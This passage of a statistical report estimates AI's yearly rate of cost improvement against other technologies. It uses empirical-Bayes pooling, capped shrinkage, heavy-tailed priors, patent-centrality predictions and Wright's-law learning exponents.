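The time horizon is slightly closer to the MIT performance data, but unlike most of MIT's measures, it doesn't include a resource such as money or space. It measures how difficult a job AI can handle, and MIT's collection has no equivalent measure for other technologies.

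Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. An increase of 0.55 on the scale corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long. This conversion gives the scale a meaningful unit, but that unit is still task length.

METR also considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its spring 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. Without longer tasks, METR cannot tell whether the horizons of newer models are still growing at the earlier pace.

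### The rates side by side

| Measure | Source | Change per year | Progress rate | Comparable with the cost databases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per token | Zhu | 7% rise | −0.07 | No, quality changes |
| Price per token of the same models | Zhu | 7% fall | 0.07 | No, misses new models |
| Price per token at constant capability | Zhu | 40% fall | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89 across methods) | Partly |
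| Cheapest token price for a fixed score | Epoch AI | 9- to 900-fold fall, median 50 | 2.2 to 6.8, median 3.9 | Partly |
| Cost of a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold fall | 1.6 to 2.3 | Yes |
| Cost of a fixed score, algorithms only | Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold fall | 1.1 | No, leaves out chips |
| Cheapest cost of a fixed score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall | 2.6 | Yes |
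| AI chip cost per unit of performance | Epoch AI | 33% fall | 0.40 | Yes, but for chips only |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold fall | 1.1 | Only after adding chip prices |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold fall (1 to 50) | 1.8 (0 to 3.9) | Only after adding chip prices |
| Training compute, catch-up | MIRI | 16- to 60-fold fall | 2.8 to 4.1 | Only after adding chip prices |
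| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 14-point rise | None | No |
| Time horizon | METR | Doubles every 89 to 196 days | 1.3 to 2.8 | No, not a cost |

The cost of reaching a fixed score, which reflects chips, margins and the number of tokens used, is the best match for the databases. It is still somewhat biased towards high rates. Both teams follow the cheapest models, so their series consist of record lows, much as MIT's performance data consist of record highs. Researchers also switch to a harder benchmark once models get nearly every question on the old one right, and prices fall fastest for scores that models have only recently reached.

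All of these price series are shorter than the ten-year minimum that Nagy and colleagues set for their database. Gundlach and colleagues have 19 months of data, and Zhu's main window is 18 months. Their error ranges do not account for the possibility that this whole period was unusual. With the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's data imply for a rate of 1.10, an estimate of that rate from only three yearly changes would have a standard error of 0.31 to 0.50, even without autocorrelation.

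### A working rate of 1.10

A threefold improvement each year, or a progress rate of 1.10, is a reasonable illustrative value for AI. It is about halfway between Zhu's main estimate of 0.51 and the 1.67 that Gundlach and colleagues found on the science exam. The two estimates have roughly opposite weaknesses. Zhu's index includes many models that few people use and does not count the tokens needed for each task. The exam result tracks only record-low costs, on a test that developers may have trained for.

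The 1.10 value is also conservative. Roodman and Bye's figures imply a rate of about 1.5 even for capabilities that are two years old. If AI looks exceptional at 1.10, it would look more so at their overall rate of 2.6. The threefold estimates for algorithms and training compute are not further evidence for 1.10, because they leave out the falling price of chips.

A forecaster who trusts one of the price series more than the others should use its rate instead. Over ten years, a rate of 0.51 compounds to about a 160-fold improvement, a rate of 1.10 to about 60,000-fold, and a rate of 1.67 to about 18 million-fold.

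## What does pooling do to AI's rate, and when should an outlier be left alone?

AI's working rate of 1.10 corresponds to a threefold improvement each year. Pooling it with other technologies can reduce that to anywhere from 1.4-fold to 2.3-fold, depending on which technologies are in the group and whether the forecaster pools the rates or their logarithms. Farmer and Lafond did not include AI in their data, so the AI figures below are this report's own calculations from the rates and volatilities in their table.

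### Four forecasts from one measured rate

The pooling formula needs a standard error for AI's rate. Suppose the 1.10 comes from eight yearly changes, a generous assumption because the main AI price series are less than half that long. For a rate of 1.10, the straight line linking speed to volatility across technologies gives a volatility of 0.86. Dividing that by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 0.30.

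| What the forecaster pools | Group average | Group spread | Weight on AI's own rate | AI's rate after pooling | Improvement per year | Improvement over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1 | 1.10 | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| Logarithms of all 53 rates | −2.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 2.3-fold | 68-fold |
| The four hardware rates | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.7-fold | 14-fold |
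| All 53 rates | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |

When the forecaster pools all 53 rates, AI's standard error is twice the group's spread, so AI's estimate keeps only a fifth of its lead over the average. When AI is pooled with the hardware group, whose four rates are close together, it keeps even less of its lead over that group's average. But its estimate is still higher than when all 53 rates are pooled, because the hardware average is more than four times the overall average. On the logarithmic scale, the spread is about three times AI's standard error of 0.28, so AI keeps nine-tenths of its lead. The average on that scale is −2.69, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.07.

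These figures assume that yearly changes are independent. Using the autocorrelation of 0.63 that matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors raises AI's standard error from 0.30 to 0.40, which lowers every pooled forecast. The five-year improvement drops from 68-fold to 35-fold with logarithms, from 14-fold to 12-fold with the hardware group, and from about 5-fold to 3-fold with all 53 rates.

Using the lower volatility of 0.54 implied by the logarithmic fit would raise the yearly improvement to 1.6-fold for plain rates and 2.7-fold for logarithms. With the higher volatility and three yearly changes instead of eight, the two results would be 1.2-fold and 1.8-fold. Another weakness of the hardware result is that four rates are too few to estimate a spread well. If they were random draws from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.05 to 0.34, which would put AI's pooled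 improvement between 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year.

Pooling plain rates also has a stranger problem. Published estimates of AI's progress rate include 0.51 and 2.6 as well as values near 1.10. Repeating the calculation for each, with the volatility that the straight line implies, gives:

| Measured rate | Yearly improvement before pooling | After pooling plain rates | After pooling logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
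| 0.51 | 1.7-fold | 1.37-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1.10 | 3.0-fold | 1.36-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2.6 | 13-fold | 1.24-fold | 6.4-fold |

Pooling plain rates gives AI a slower forecast when its measured rate is faster. The standard error grows almost in proportion to the measured rate, so the weight on AI's own record falls faster than its lead over the other technologies grows. A forecaster who learned that AI had been improving 13-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold would have to forecast slower progress, which makes no sense. The logarithmic version keeps the three estimates in the same order as the measured rates, which is a good reason to prefer it for a technology this fast, even though it cannot represent a lasting reversal.

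### How far outside the group AI lies

AI's measured rate is about 6.5 spreads above the average of the 53 technologies on the ordinary scale and 3.3 above it on the logarithmic scale. A bell curve would produce a true rate at least 6.5 spreads above its average about once in 25 billion draws, and one at least 3.3 spreads above it about once in 2,000. If AI's true rate is 1.10, the bell curve on the ordinary scale cannot be right.

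However, 1.10 is a measured rate, and measured rates vary more than true ones. For a technology with AI's standard error, the model predicts that measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.34, not 0.15. That puts AI only 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and about one in 600 draws from a bell curve would be higher. With logarithms, AI is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, or about one in 1,100. AI is still surprising, but much of its apparent impossibility comes from ignoring the uncertainty in its rate.

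The other technologies are better evidence that the bell curve's upper tail is too thin. Transistors, DNA sequencing and hard disks each lie more than 2.4 standard deviations above the average, after allowing for their own sampling errors. A bell curve would put about one technology in 120 that far above the average, so the expected number among 53 is less than 0.5.

Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains that when a bell curve for the group and a bell curve for the sampling error are far apart, the estimate lands between them, where neither source puts much probability. This happens because both curves have thin tails, so each makes values near the other's centre extremely unlikely. AI's pooled rate of 0.31 is an example, since it lies 2.6 standard errors below AI's own measurement and 1.3 spreads above the group's average. Its nominal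 95% range, from 0.04 to 0.57, includes hardly any of the rates that AI's own data support.

### Capping the adjustment

Tweedie's formula shows how the shape of the tail determines the amount of shrinkage. Let $f$ be the distribution of measured rates that the forecaster expects for technologies with standard error $s$. The best estimate of a technology's true rate is then

$$\text{pooled rate} = \hat r + s^2\,\frac{d}{d\hat r}\ln f(\hat r)$$

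Above the group average, $f$ falls as the measured rate rises, so the slope of $\ln f$ is negative and the estimate moves down. On a bell curve, that slope gets steeper in proportion to the distance from the average, so the adjustment grows without limit as the rate gets more extreme. To keep extreme rates from being pulled so far toward the average, a forecaster needs a distribution whose tail falls more slowly.

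Efron and Morris used a direct solution, the limited-translation estimator. It shrinks every estimate by the usual amount, unless that would move it more than a fixed number of standard errors, $c$, from the measured value. For a technology above the average,

$$\text{capped rate} = \hat r - \min\left\{(1-\lambda)(\hat r - R),\; c\,s\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the technology's own rate and $R$ is the group average. Full shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations, from .400 to .290. With a cap of 0.68 it stopped at .351, close to the .346 that he went on to hit. The cap changed the estimates for seven of the 18 players.

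The cap made Thurman Munson's estimate clearly worse. He started at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage put him at .244, but the cap held him at .218. Over all 18 players, the 0.68 cap produced a total squared error about 16% higher than full shrinkage did. A looser cap, which put Clemente at .334, reduced the total by about 10%. The main benefit of a cap is protection against the worst case. With full shrinkage, the expected squared error for an unusual player could reach 4.6 times that of his unadjusted average. The 0.68 cap limits it to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the average gain from pooling.

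Pooling all 53 plain rates lowers AI's estimate by 0.79, or 2.6 standard errors. Capping the move at one standard error leaves the estimate at 0.80, which is a 2.2-fold improvement a year and 54-fold over five years. Pooling within the hardware group gives the same capped estimate, because it too would move AI by more than one standard error. On the logarithmic scale, full pooling moves AI by slightly less than one standard error, so the cap has no effect and the result stays at 2.3-fold a year. The cap therefore removes most of the disagreement between the groups and scales, but once AI is far enough above the group, its estimate depends only on its own record and the size of the cap, so the other technologies have almost no influence.

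The forecaster still has to choose that size. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, derive the rule from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann's 1952 proposal to minimise the average error under the assumed distribution while limiting the expected error for any single true value. This is equivalent to guarding against the worst case when some share of the group comes from a completely unknown distribution. They use the least informative distribution of measured values that such a mixture allows, which is a bell curve with exponential tails. The slope of $\ln f$ is constant in those tails, so Tweedie's formula moves every distant value by the same amount.

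Their result links each cap to a share of technologies that do not fit the bell curve. For a technology with AI's standard error and the average and spread of the 53 plain rates, the figures are:

| Cap, in standard errors | Share that may not fit | AI's rate | Improvement per year | Improvement over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 25% | 0.89 | 2.4-fold | 87-fold |
| 1 | 11% | 0.80 | 2.2-fold | 54-fold |
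| 2 | 0.4% | 0.49 | 1.6-fold | 12-fold |
| None | 0% | 0.31 | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |

Five of the 53 technologies, or 9%, improve far faster than the rest, so a cap near one standard error suits this database. A cap of two standard errors would imply that such exceptions are much rarer than they have been.

### Heavier tails

A forecaster can get a similar effect without adding a cap to the bell curve, by assuming from the start that extreme rates are more common. Pericchi and Pérez compared three distributions for the batters' true abilities, matched so that the middle half of each covered the same range. With the bell curve, shrinkage grew without limit as a player's distance from the average increased. The double exponential, which has heavier tails, behaved much like a cap. With the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the group's influence on a player faded as that distance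 increased.

With the same estimates of the group's average and spread, the three distributions give estimates for Clemente of .290, .304 and .314. The Cauchy version also reduced the mean squared error across all 18 players by 5% compared with the bell curve. These are modest gains on one famous dataset, and the bell curve scored slightly better on two standard measures for choosing between models.

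With the spread of the 53 plain rates, the matched Cauchy distribution gives AI a rate of 0.79, which is again 2.2-fold a year, or about 52-fold over five years. On the logarithmic scale, AI is much further from the group relative to its own standard error, so the group has almost no effect on AI's rate under the Cauchy distribution. The rate is then 1.05, or 2.8-fold a year and about 190-fold over five years.

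Heavy tails help less when the group is very uniform. Gagnon shows that Student t distributions, including the Cauchy, cannot resolve a conflict caused by an extremely small assumed spread. The 48 slow technologies have a spread of only 0.03, and a Cauchy distribution matched to them still pulls AI's estimated rate down to about 1.9-fold a year.

In arguing for discarding the group, Gagnon also assumes that the data are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a large, well-designed sample, but much of the dispute about AI is over the quality of the measurement.

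Heavy tails can just as easily make a model discard AI's own record. Hayashi (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, describes Philip Dawid's 1973 proof that an extreme observation has no effect on the estimate if the observation comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the prior information does not. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) shows this by moving one data point steadily away from the others. The regression line moves with that point if the errors are normal, but not if they follow a Student t distribution.

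A forecaster who suspects AI's measurement would therefore use a heavy-tailed distribution for its sampling error and keep the bell curve for the group. With a Cauchy error matched to AI's standard error, the estimate drops from the measured rate of 1.10, or 3.0-fold a year, to 0.16, or 1.2-fold. With the heavy tail on the group instead, the estimate was 2.2-fold. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether AI's measurement or the group is less reliable before heavy tails can resolve the conflict between them.

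### Inside the group or outside it

Medical statisticians face a similar choice in basket trials, which test one treatment in several groups of patients ("baskets"). Pooling the response rates gives better estimates for small baskets, but it can mislead if one basket responds differently from the others. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes a mixture model in which each basket has some probability of belonging to the pool. Researchers analyse the basket both with the pool and on its own, then weight the two results by the updated probabilities that it does or does not belong.

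*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* suggests starting with a 50% probability of belonging to the pool unless there is a strong reason to choose another value. For AI, suppose the pool is the bell curve for the 53 plain rates, and outside the pool AI's rate comes from a much wider bell curve with the same average and a spread of 1. The measured rate of 1.10 then lowers the probability that AI belongs to the pool from 50% to 6%. Combining the analyses inside and outside the pool gives a 2.6-fold improvement a year and about 130-fold over five years.

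The result depends heavily on assumptions about a technology outside the pool. If the wider curve has a spread of 10 instead of 1, it puts so much probability on absurd rates that a rate of 1.10 becomes weaker evidence for that curve, and the probability that AI belongs to the pool rises to 29%. With the spread at 1, a forecaster who starts with a 90% probability that AI belongs to the pool, instead of 50%, ends at 37% and expects a 2.1-fold improvement a year. The method makes the choice explicit, but the starting probability remains important because AI has only one short record.

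Another kind of mixture divides the 53 technologies into 48 slow ones and five fast ones. The fast group has an average rate of 0.55 and a spread of 0.18. Pooling AI with this group gives AI a rate of 0.69, which is a 2.0-fold improvement a year and 32-fold over five years. This compares AI with technologies that have also sustained rapid improvement, some of them for decades.

AI almost certainly belongs with the fast technologies if its volatility depends on its group, as the data suggest. None of the 48 slow technologies has a volatility above 0.15. With a volatility of 0.15, eight yearly changes would give a standard error of only 0.05, so luck could not plausibly turn a true rate of 0.06 into a measured rate of 1.10. If AI's volatility is instead 0.86 whichever group it belongs to, there is about a 10% chance that AI is a slow technology and owes its measured rate to luck, which would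 lower the combined forecast to 1.9-fold a year.

The weakness of this calculation is that it groups technologies by their outcomes. DNA sequencing and laser diodes are in the fast group because they improved quickly, so the group contains no technology that looked promising and then disappointed. Placing AI in that group because it too has been fast also uses its measured rate twice. The gap between the groups may also partly reflect which technologies are in the database. No cost rate lies between 0.12 and 0.36, but MIT's separate series for DNA sequencing has a rate of 0.29.

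A forecaster could have grouped the technologies before looking at their rates, for example by whether they process information. That would have put transistors, memory chips and hard disks together. DNA sequencing has the highest rate in the fast group and raises AI's result from 1.7-fold to 2.0-fold, but it would be hard to include on that basis.

### Chosen for its speed

Forecasters single out AI partly for its speed, and a technology chosen for its high measured rate tends to have been lucky. AI's rate therefore seems to need more shrinkage than that of a technology picked at random. If 54 technologies all had a true rate of 0.11 and AI's standard error, the highest measured rate among them would typically be about 0.80. Luck alone could produce a rate that looks revolutionary, though not usually one as high as 1.10.

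The batting averages show how large the correction should be. The top four batters averaged .367 over their first 45 at-bats and .286 for the rest of the season, keeping about a fifth of their lead over the group average of .265. Efron and Morris's method had kept almost exactly that share of every player's difference from the group average, and it needed no extra deduction for the leaders. If the model of the group is right, the pooling formula already corrects for choosing a technology by its measured rate, and a second deduction would correct for the same luck twice.

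The formula does not correct for selection among measurements of AI. A forecaster who became interested in AI because of a striking price decline may also choose a price series that shows a striking decline, or start the series just before prices collapsed. The measured rate is then too high, and the standard error of 0.30 does not include this error. Doubling the standard error to allow roughly for it lowers the result of pooling logarithms from 2.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. This objection is harder to answer than the general one about luck, because nobody has a random sample of ways to measure AI.

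A rate far above the others is evidence against exchangeability, and so an argument against more shrinkage, but the evidence is weaker than a distance of 6.5 spreads suggests. If the rates of 54 technologies fitted the bell curve, the chance that at least one would be as far out as AI, allowing for sampling error, would be about 9% with plain rates and 5% with logarithms. If the shocks are as autocorrelated as Farmer and Lafond found, the chance for plain rates rises to about 45%, because AI's own rate becomes so uncertain.

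If AI's rate had a standard error of only 0.05, the case for treating it as an outlier would be much stronger. The rate would be more than six standard deviations above the average even after allowing for noise, and almost nobody would defend the assumption that rates follow a bell curve. But the pooled rate would then be 1.00, so treating AI as an outlier would hardly change the forecast. Pooling changes the forecast most when the measured rate is imprecise, which is also when the rate is poor evidence that a technology is exceptional.

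A short, volatile record alone therefore cannot justify exempting a technology from pooling. Without independent evidence like the evidence Efron and Morris had about Clemente, a cap or a heavy-tailed distribution is easier to defend than a full exemption. Both apply the same rule to every technology and allow for some exceptions without anyone having to name them in advance.

### A five-year forecast and its error band

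After five years, the central forecasts range from 5-fold to 243-fold, a difference of a factor of about 50. AI could also end up far from any of them. Under Farmer and Lafond's error law, with eight past changes, a volatility of 0.86 and an autocorrelation of 0.63, the five-year forecast error in log cost has a standard deviation of 3.16, or a factor of about 24 in either direction.

The range within one standard deviation of AI's unpooled trend runs from a 10-fold to a 5,700-fold improvement. Assuming a bell curve, the 95% range runs from a doubling of costs to a 120,000-fold fall, and there is a 4% chance that AI will be no cheaper than today. That is close to the 5% chance for solar modules over 17 years, because AI's trend is much faster than solar's but also much less predictable.

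Pooling the rates can narrow this band only slightly, because future shocks alone would typically throw the forecast off by a factor of 12. The width depends more on the volatility, which the forecaster has extrapolated from slower technologies. If the volatility is 0.54, the lower estimate, one standard deviation is a factor of about seven.

The error band also makes it hard to test the pooled forecasts against one another. If AI improves 50-fold over the next five years, the result will be within about one standard deviation of both the slowest and the fastest central forecasts. A series of yearly prices for a fixed set of tasks would help sooner, because forecasters could measure AI's volatility instead of extrapolating it. If AI's yearly changes were much steadier than 0.86 implies, its own record would deserve more weight even without many more years of data.

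## Is AI still unusual once its type and its inputs are taken into account?

Roberto Clemente's earlier seasons could have improved his forecast without exempting him from pooling. A forecaster would predict each player's batting average from his previous seasons, then pull his early-season average towards that prediction instead of towards the average for all 18 players. For Clemente, that prediction would have been high.

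The same approach could work for AI. AI improves much faster than the average technology, but it may improve at an ordinary pace for software, or for a field that uses several times more computing power every year. This approach assumes conditional exchangeability, which means the forecaster has no reason to expect AI to improve faster or slower than other technologies that share certain known traits.

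### A separate target for each technology

The basic pooling formula moves every rate towards one group average. A regression replaces that average with a prediction for each technology. If $x_j$ is a trait of technology $j$, the true rates follow

$$r_j \sim N(a + b\,x_j,\; B_x^2)$$

and the pooled rate becomes

$$\text{pooled rate}_j = \lambda_j\,\hat r_j + (1-\lambda_j)(a + b\,x_j)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the regression, and $B_x$ is the spread of true rates around the regression's predictions. $B_x$ replaces the group's spread $B$ in the weight $\lambda_j$. If the trait explains 64% of the variance in true rates, $B_x$ is $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$ times $B$.

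A trait that helps predict progress rates moves the target toward which AI's estimate is pulled, probably closer to AI's measured rate. It also narrows the spread of rates around that target, which makes technologies with the same trait a better guide and reduces the weight on AI's own record. A forecaster who learns that AI belongs to a fast class should therefore rely less on AI's short record than before.

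Forecasters have to justify the trait with evidence other than AI's speed, as they would any grouping. If they try dozens of traits on 30 technologies, some will also fit the progress rates by chance.

### What patents predict

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) looked for such a trait in patent records. Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network in which a patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. For each of MIT's 30 technology domains, they averaged the centrality of the patents that the domain's patents cite. A domain scores highly if it builds on inventions that many other inventions also build on.

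Triulzi and Magee describe how the team corrected for changes in patenting habits over the decades by comparing each patent's centrality with its value in 1,000 randomised networks, then ranking the result against patents filed in the same year. The final score runs from zero to one. The team chose a predictor by repeatedly fitting a regression to a random half of the domains and testing it on the other half. The centrality of cited patents was among the most reliable variables it tried and accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

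With $c$ for centrality, the published predictions lie very close to

$$\ln(\text{predicted rate}) \approx 6.2\,c - 4.84$$

so a rise of 0.1 in centrality raises the predicted rate by about 86%.

| Domain | Centrality of cited patents | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Wind | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Solar | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
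| Optical telecommunication | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Integrated circuits | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Electronic computation | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.33 |

Across all 30 domains, the logarithms of the observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.98, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.60. A typical prediction is therefore off by a factor of about 1.8. This is clearly better than using one average for every domain, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

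The error for electronic computation matters most for AI. Electronic computation has the most central cited patents of any domain, and its predicted rate is three times the observed one. Part of the gap probably arises because the performance measure, computations per second, leaves out the falling price of computers.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method to nearly the whole US patent system, which they divided into 1,757 domains. The predicted rates average 19% a year with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and 83% of the domains fall below 25%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that rates in the later journal version range from 2% for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information over several channels. Because the model predicts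 logarithmic slopes, 216% should correspond to a progress rate of 2.16, or an almost ninefold improvement each year.

In this much larger collection, AI's working rate of 1.10 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 6.5 in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. The 20 fastest domains in the 2020 version are all software. MIT News quotes Magee as saying that the domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips are mainly based on software and algorithms.

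This fits the idea that AI is a normal member of a fast-improving class, but none of the 30 domains used to build the model is software, and the fastest of them improves at 0.65 a year. A predicted rate of 2.16 requires a centrality of about 0.90, well above that of electronic computation, for which the model already predicted far too high a rate. These predictions are also hard to test because long-term measurements for software are lacking.

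*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024) applies the same method to branches of AI. It starts from the premise that there is no precise way to compare the performance of different AI methods. Its results suggest that rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning and knowledge representation are important for AI's future. Patents record this field slowly and incompletely, and a rate estimated from citations doesn't measure how much cheaper or better AI has become. Such a rate could serve as a target for pooling, but it can't replace AI's own record.

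If AI's patents cite inventions as central as those behind integrated circuits, the target is 0.44. With a log spread of 0.60 and a log standard error of 0.28 for AI, pooling keeps 82% of the log distance between AI's measured rate and the target, which gives a pooled rate of 0.93, or 2.5-fold a year. AI's measured rate would be 1.4 standard deviations above expectation, and about one such technology in 12 would have a faster measured rate. If AI's patents instead resemble those for electronic computation, the target is 1.02 and AI is hardly unusual. But that conclusion relies on a prediction that was wrong by a factor of three for electronic computation itself.

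### Why some designs improve faster

Centrality doesn't explain what makes a technology easy to improve. In 2011, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues proposed one explanation, design complexity. In their model, engineers improve a product by trial and error. Changing one component also means changing the others it depends on, and engineers keep the new versions only if they cost less in total.

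Let $d$ be the number of components that have to change together, and $c$ the product's cost as a fraction of its starting cost. In the simplest case, the chance that a random new version is cheaper is proportional to $c^d$, because all the parts have to turn out cheap at once. A success lowers the cost by an amount roughly proportional to $c$. With $n$ for the number of attempts,

$$\frac{dc}{dn} \propto -c^{\,d+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \propto n^{-1/d}$$

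If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with a learning exponent of $1/d$. Cost halves with each doubling of cumulative production when every component can change on its own ($d = 1$), but falls by only 21% when three have to change together ($d = 3$). A technology with few connections between its parts should therefore improve faster for the same effort.

Experiments suggest that AI software is not easy to change piece by piece. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested changes in how developers train language models, including the shift to the transformer, the network design behind today's models. If the separate gains had multiplied, the full set of changes would have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 21.7, but it cut it by a factor of 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, interactions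 between the changes removed about a third of the expected gain. This makes $d = 1$ implausible for AI, though it doesn't give a value of $d$.

The age of a series also affects the comparison. A 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues examined superexponential trends in information technology, in which the progress rate itself rises. If a rate grew by 2% a year for 38 years, the length of the transistor series, it would end at about 1.4 times its average. Comparing AI's recent rate with long averages for older hardware would then make AI look more unusual than it is. However, AI chips have improved slightly more slowly than the transistor average, so recent hardware gives no reason to raise the target.

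### AI's learning exponent

Inputs may explain more of AI's rate of progress than its type does. Under Wright's law, a technology's rate of progress is its learning exponent times the yearly increase in the log of its cumulative production, or experience. A technology can therefore improve quickly because its costs respond strongly to experience or because it accumulates experience quickly.

For AI, the usual stand-in for experience is the compute used to train models. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models and note that the trend is steeper for the top-performing models. At fivefold a year, the logarithm of compute rises by 1.61. A threefold yearly improvement then implies a learning exponent of

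$$w = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5} \approx 0.68$$

which means a 38% fall in cost with each doubling of compute.

The table compares this with products from Lafond and colleagues.

| Technology | Yearly growth in log experience | Learning exponent | Fall in cost per doubling | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.61 | 0.91 | 47% | 0.59 |
| Transistors | 0.58 | 0.85 | 44% | 0.50 |
| Memory chips | 0.63 | 0.68 | 38% | 0.45 |
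| Solar modules | 0.32 | 0.38 | 23% | 0.12 |
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | 0.27 | 17% | 0.29 |
| Wind turbines | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.04 |
| AI (implied) | 1.61 | 0.68 | 38% | 1.10 |

AI's exponent is the same as that of memory chips and lower than those of transistors and hard disks. AI stands out because its input grows almost twice as fast as that of laser diodes, which have the fastest input growth of the 51 products.

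Textbook examples of Wright's law often use a 20% fall per doubling, an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, fivefold annual growth in compute would improve AI only 1.7-fold a year, so its actual pace would look exceptional. The median exponent of the 51 products is 0.61, a 34% fall per doubling, which would give 2.6-fold. Neither exponent is a good standard. The median is high partly because many of the products, such as American milk, grew slowly, which inflates the exponent.

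A fairer comparison uses only the 13 of the 51 products whose experience grew quickly, meaning that log experience rose by more than 0.2 a year. Their median exponent is 0.38, which means a 23% fall per doubling of experience. Their average exponent is 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

AI's exponent can be pooled with these 13 in the same way as a progress rate. Dividing AI's standard error of 0.30 by 1.61 gives a standard error of 0.19 on the exponent, so AI's own value gets a weight of 0.64 and the pooled exponent is 0.59. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, AI's progress rate is 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year and about 117-fold over five years. AI's exponent is only 0.8 standard deviations above the average for the 13 products, and about one in five products would have a higher measured exponent.

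That result depends on the measured rate. Other published estimates give very different exponents with the same growth in compute:

| AI's measured progress rate | Implied learning exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 1.10 | 0.68 | 38% |
| 1.67 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 2.6 | 1.62 | 67% |

If AI's rate were above about 1.47, its exponent would exceed that of hard disks, the highest of the 13. Rapid growth in compute can therefore explain the working rate of 1.10, but not the steepest price declines.

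A forecaster who uses inputs also has to predict them. If training compute grew only as fast as cumulative transistor production did, at 0.58 a year, the pooled exponent would give a progress rate of 0.34, or 1.4-fold a year. That is about the same as the forecast from pooling AI with all 53 plain rates.

### Whether compute counts as experience

For AI, the product whose price falls is an answered question or a completed task, but training compute measures the arithmetic used to make the model. Replacing annual compute with cumulative compute changes the exponent little, because the total grows at the same rate as the annual amount when that amount grows exponentially. Replacing compute with a different unit changes the exponent considerably.

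If the forecaster measures experience by money spent, AI's exponent is 0.91, equal to that of hard disks. AI chips have become cheaper by about 0.40 a year in natural logarithms, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow by 1.21, or about 3.4-fold, a year. If the forecaster instead counts completed tasks, and spending on them also grows by 1.21 a year, that growth and falling prices together raise the number of tasks by 2.31 a year, and the exponent drops to 0.48. The task count is closest to how the other products measure experience, but this calculation assumes that spending on running models grows as fast as spending on training them.

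AI differs even more from older technologies in how fast spending grows. Transistor production grew by 0.59 a year while the price fell by 0.50, so total spending rose by only about 0.09. Total spending barely changed for hard disks and rose by nearly 0.2 for memory chips and solar modules. Spending on AI training compute would be growing several times faster than spending in any of these industries. Transistors improved for decades with little growth in annual spending, but AI's pace so far has come with budgets that more than triple each year. Budgets cannot keep growing that fast for as long as the transistor record lasted.

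### When falling costs drive production

The reverse effect, which Lafond and colleagues leave out of their model, can produce the same pattern as Wright's law. Suppose a product gets cheaper at a rate $r$ for reasons unrelated to production, and buyers respond by purchasing more. If every 1% fall in price raises production by $\varepsilon$%, production grows at $\varepsilon r$. Over a long period, experience grows at that rate too, and the measured learning exponent is

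$$w = \frac{r}{\varepsilon r} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent then describes how buyers behave and gives no information about learning. If total spending on a product stays constant, $\varepsilon$ and the exponent are both 1. Spending on hard disks is almost constant, so this explanation would give an exponent close to their 0.91.

Companies may similarly have expanded AI training because models were getting cheaper and more useful. This response, rather than learning, could explain the exponent of 0.68. If so, slower growth in compute might reduce AI's progress rate by much less than in the Wright's-law forecast.

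Two results cited by Lafond and colleagues support caution about attributing progress entirely to growth in inputs. Jeffrey Funk and Magee showed that technologies can improve substantially without accumulating much production. Magee and colleagues found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patent output, a measure of effort, did not grow exponentially. If growth in inputs fully determined progress, costs in those fields should have followed the irregular path of effort.

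### Gains that depend on scale

AI research provides more direct evidence that compute matters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the earlier paper led by Anson Ho, treated better algorithms as a trend over time. Gundlach and colleagues put its estimate at a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed for a given result between 2012 and 2023, then tried to identify which inventions had produced that reduction.

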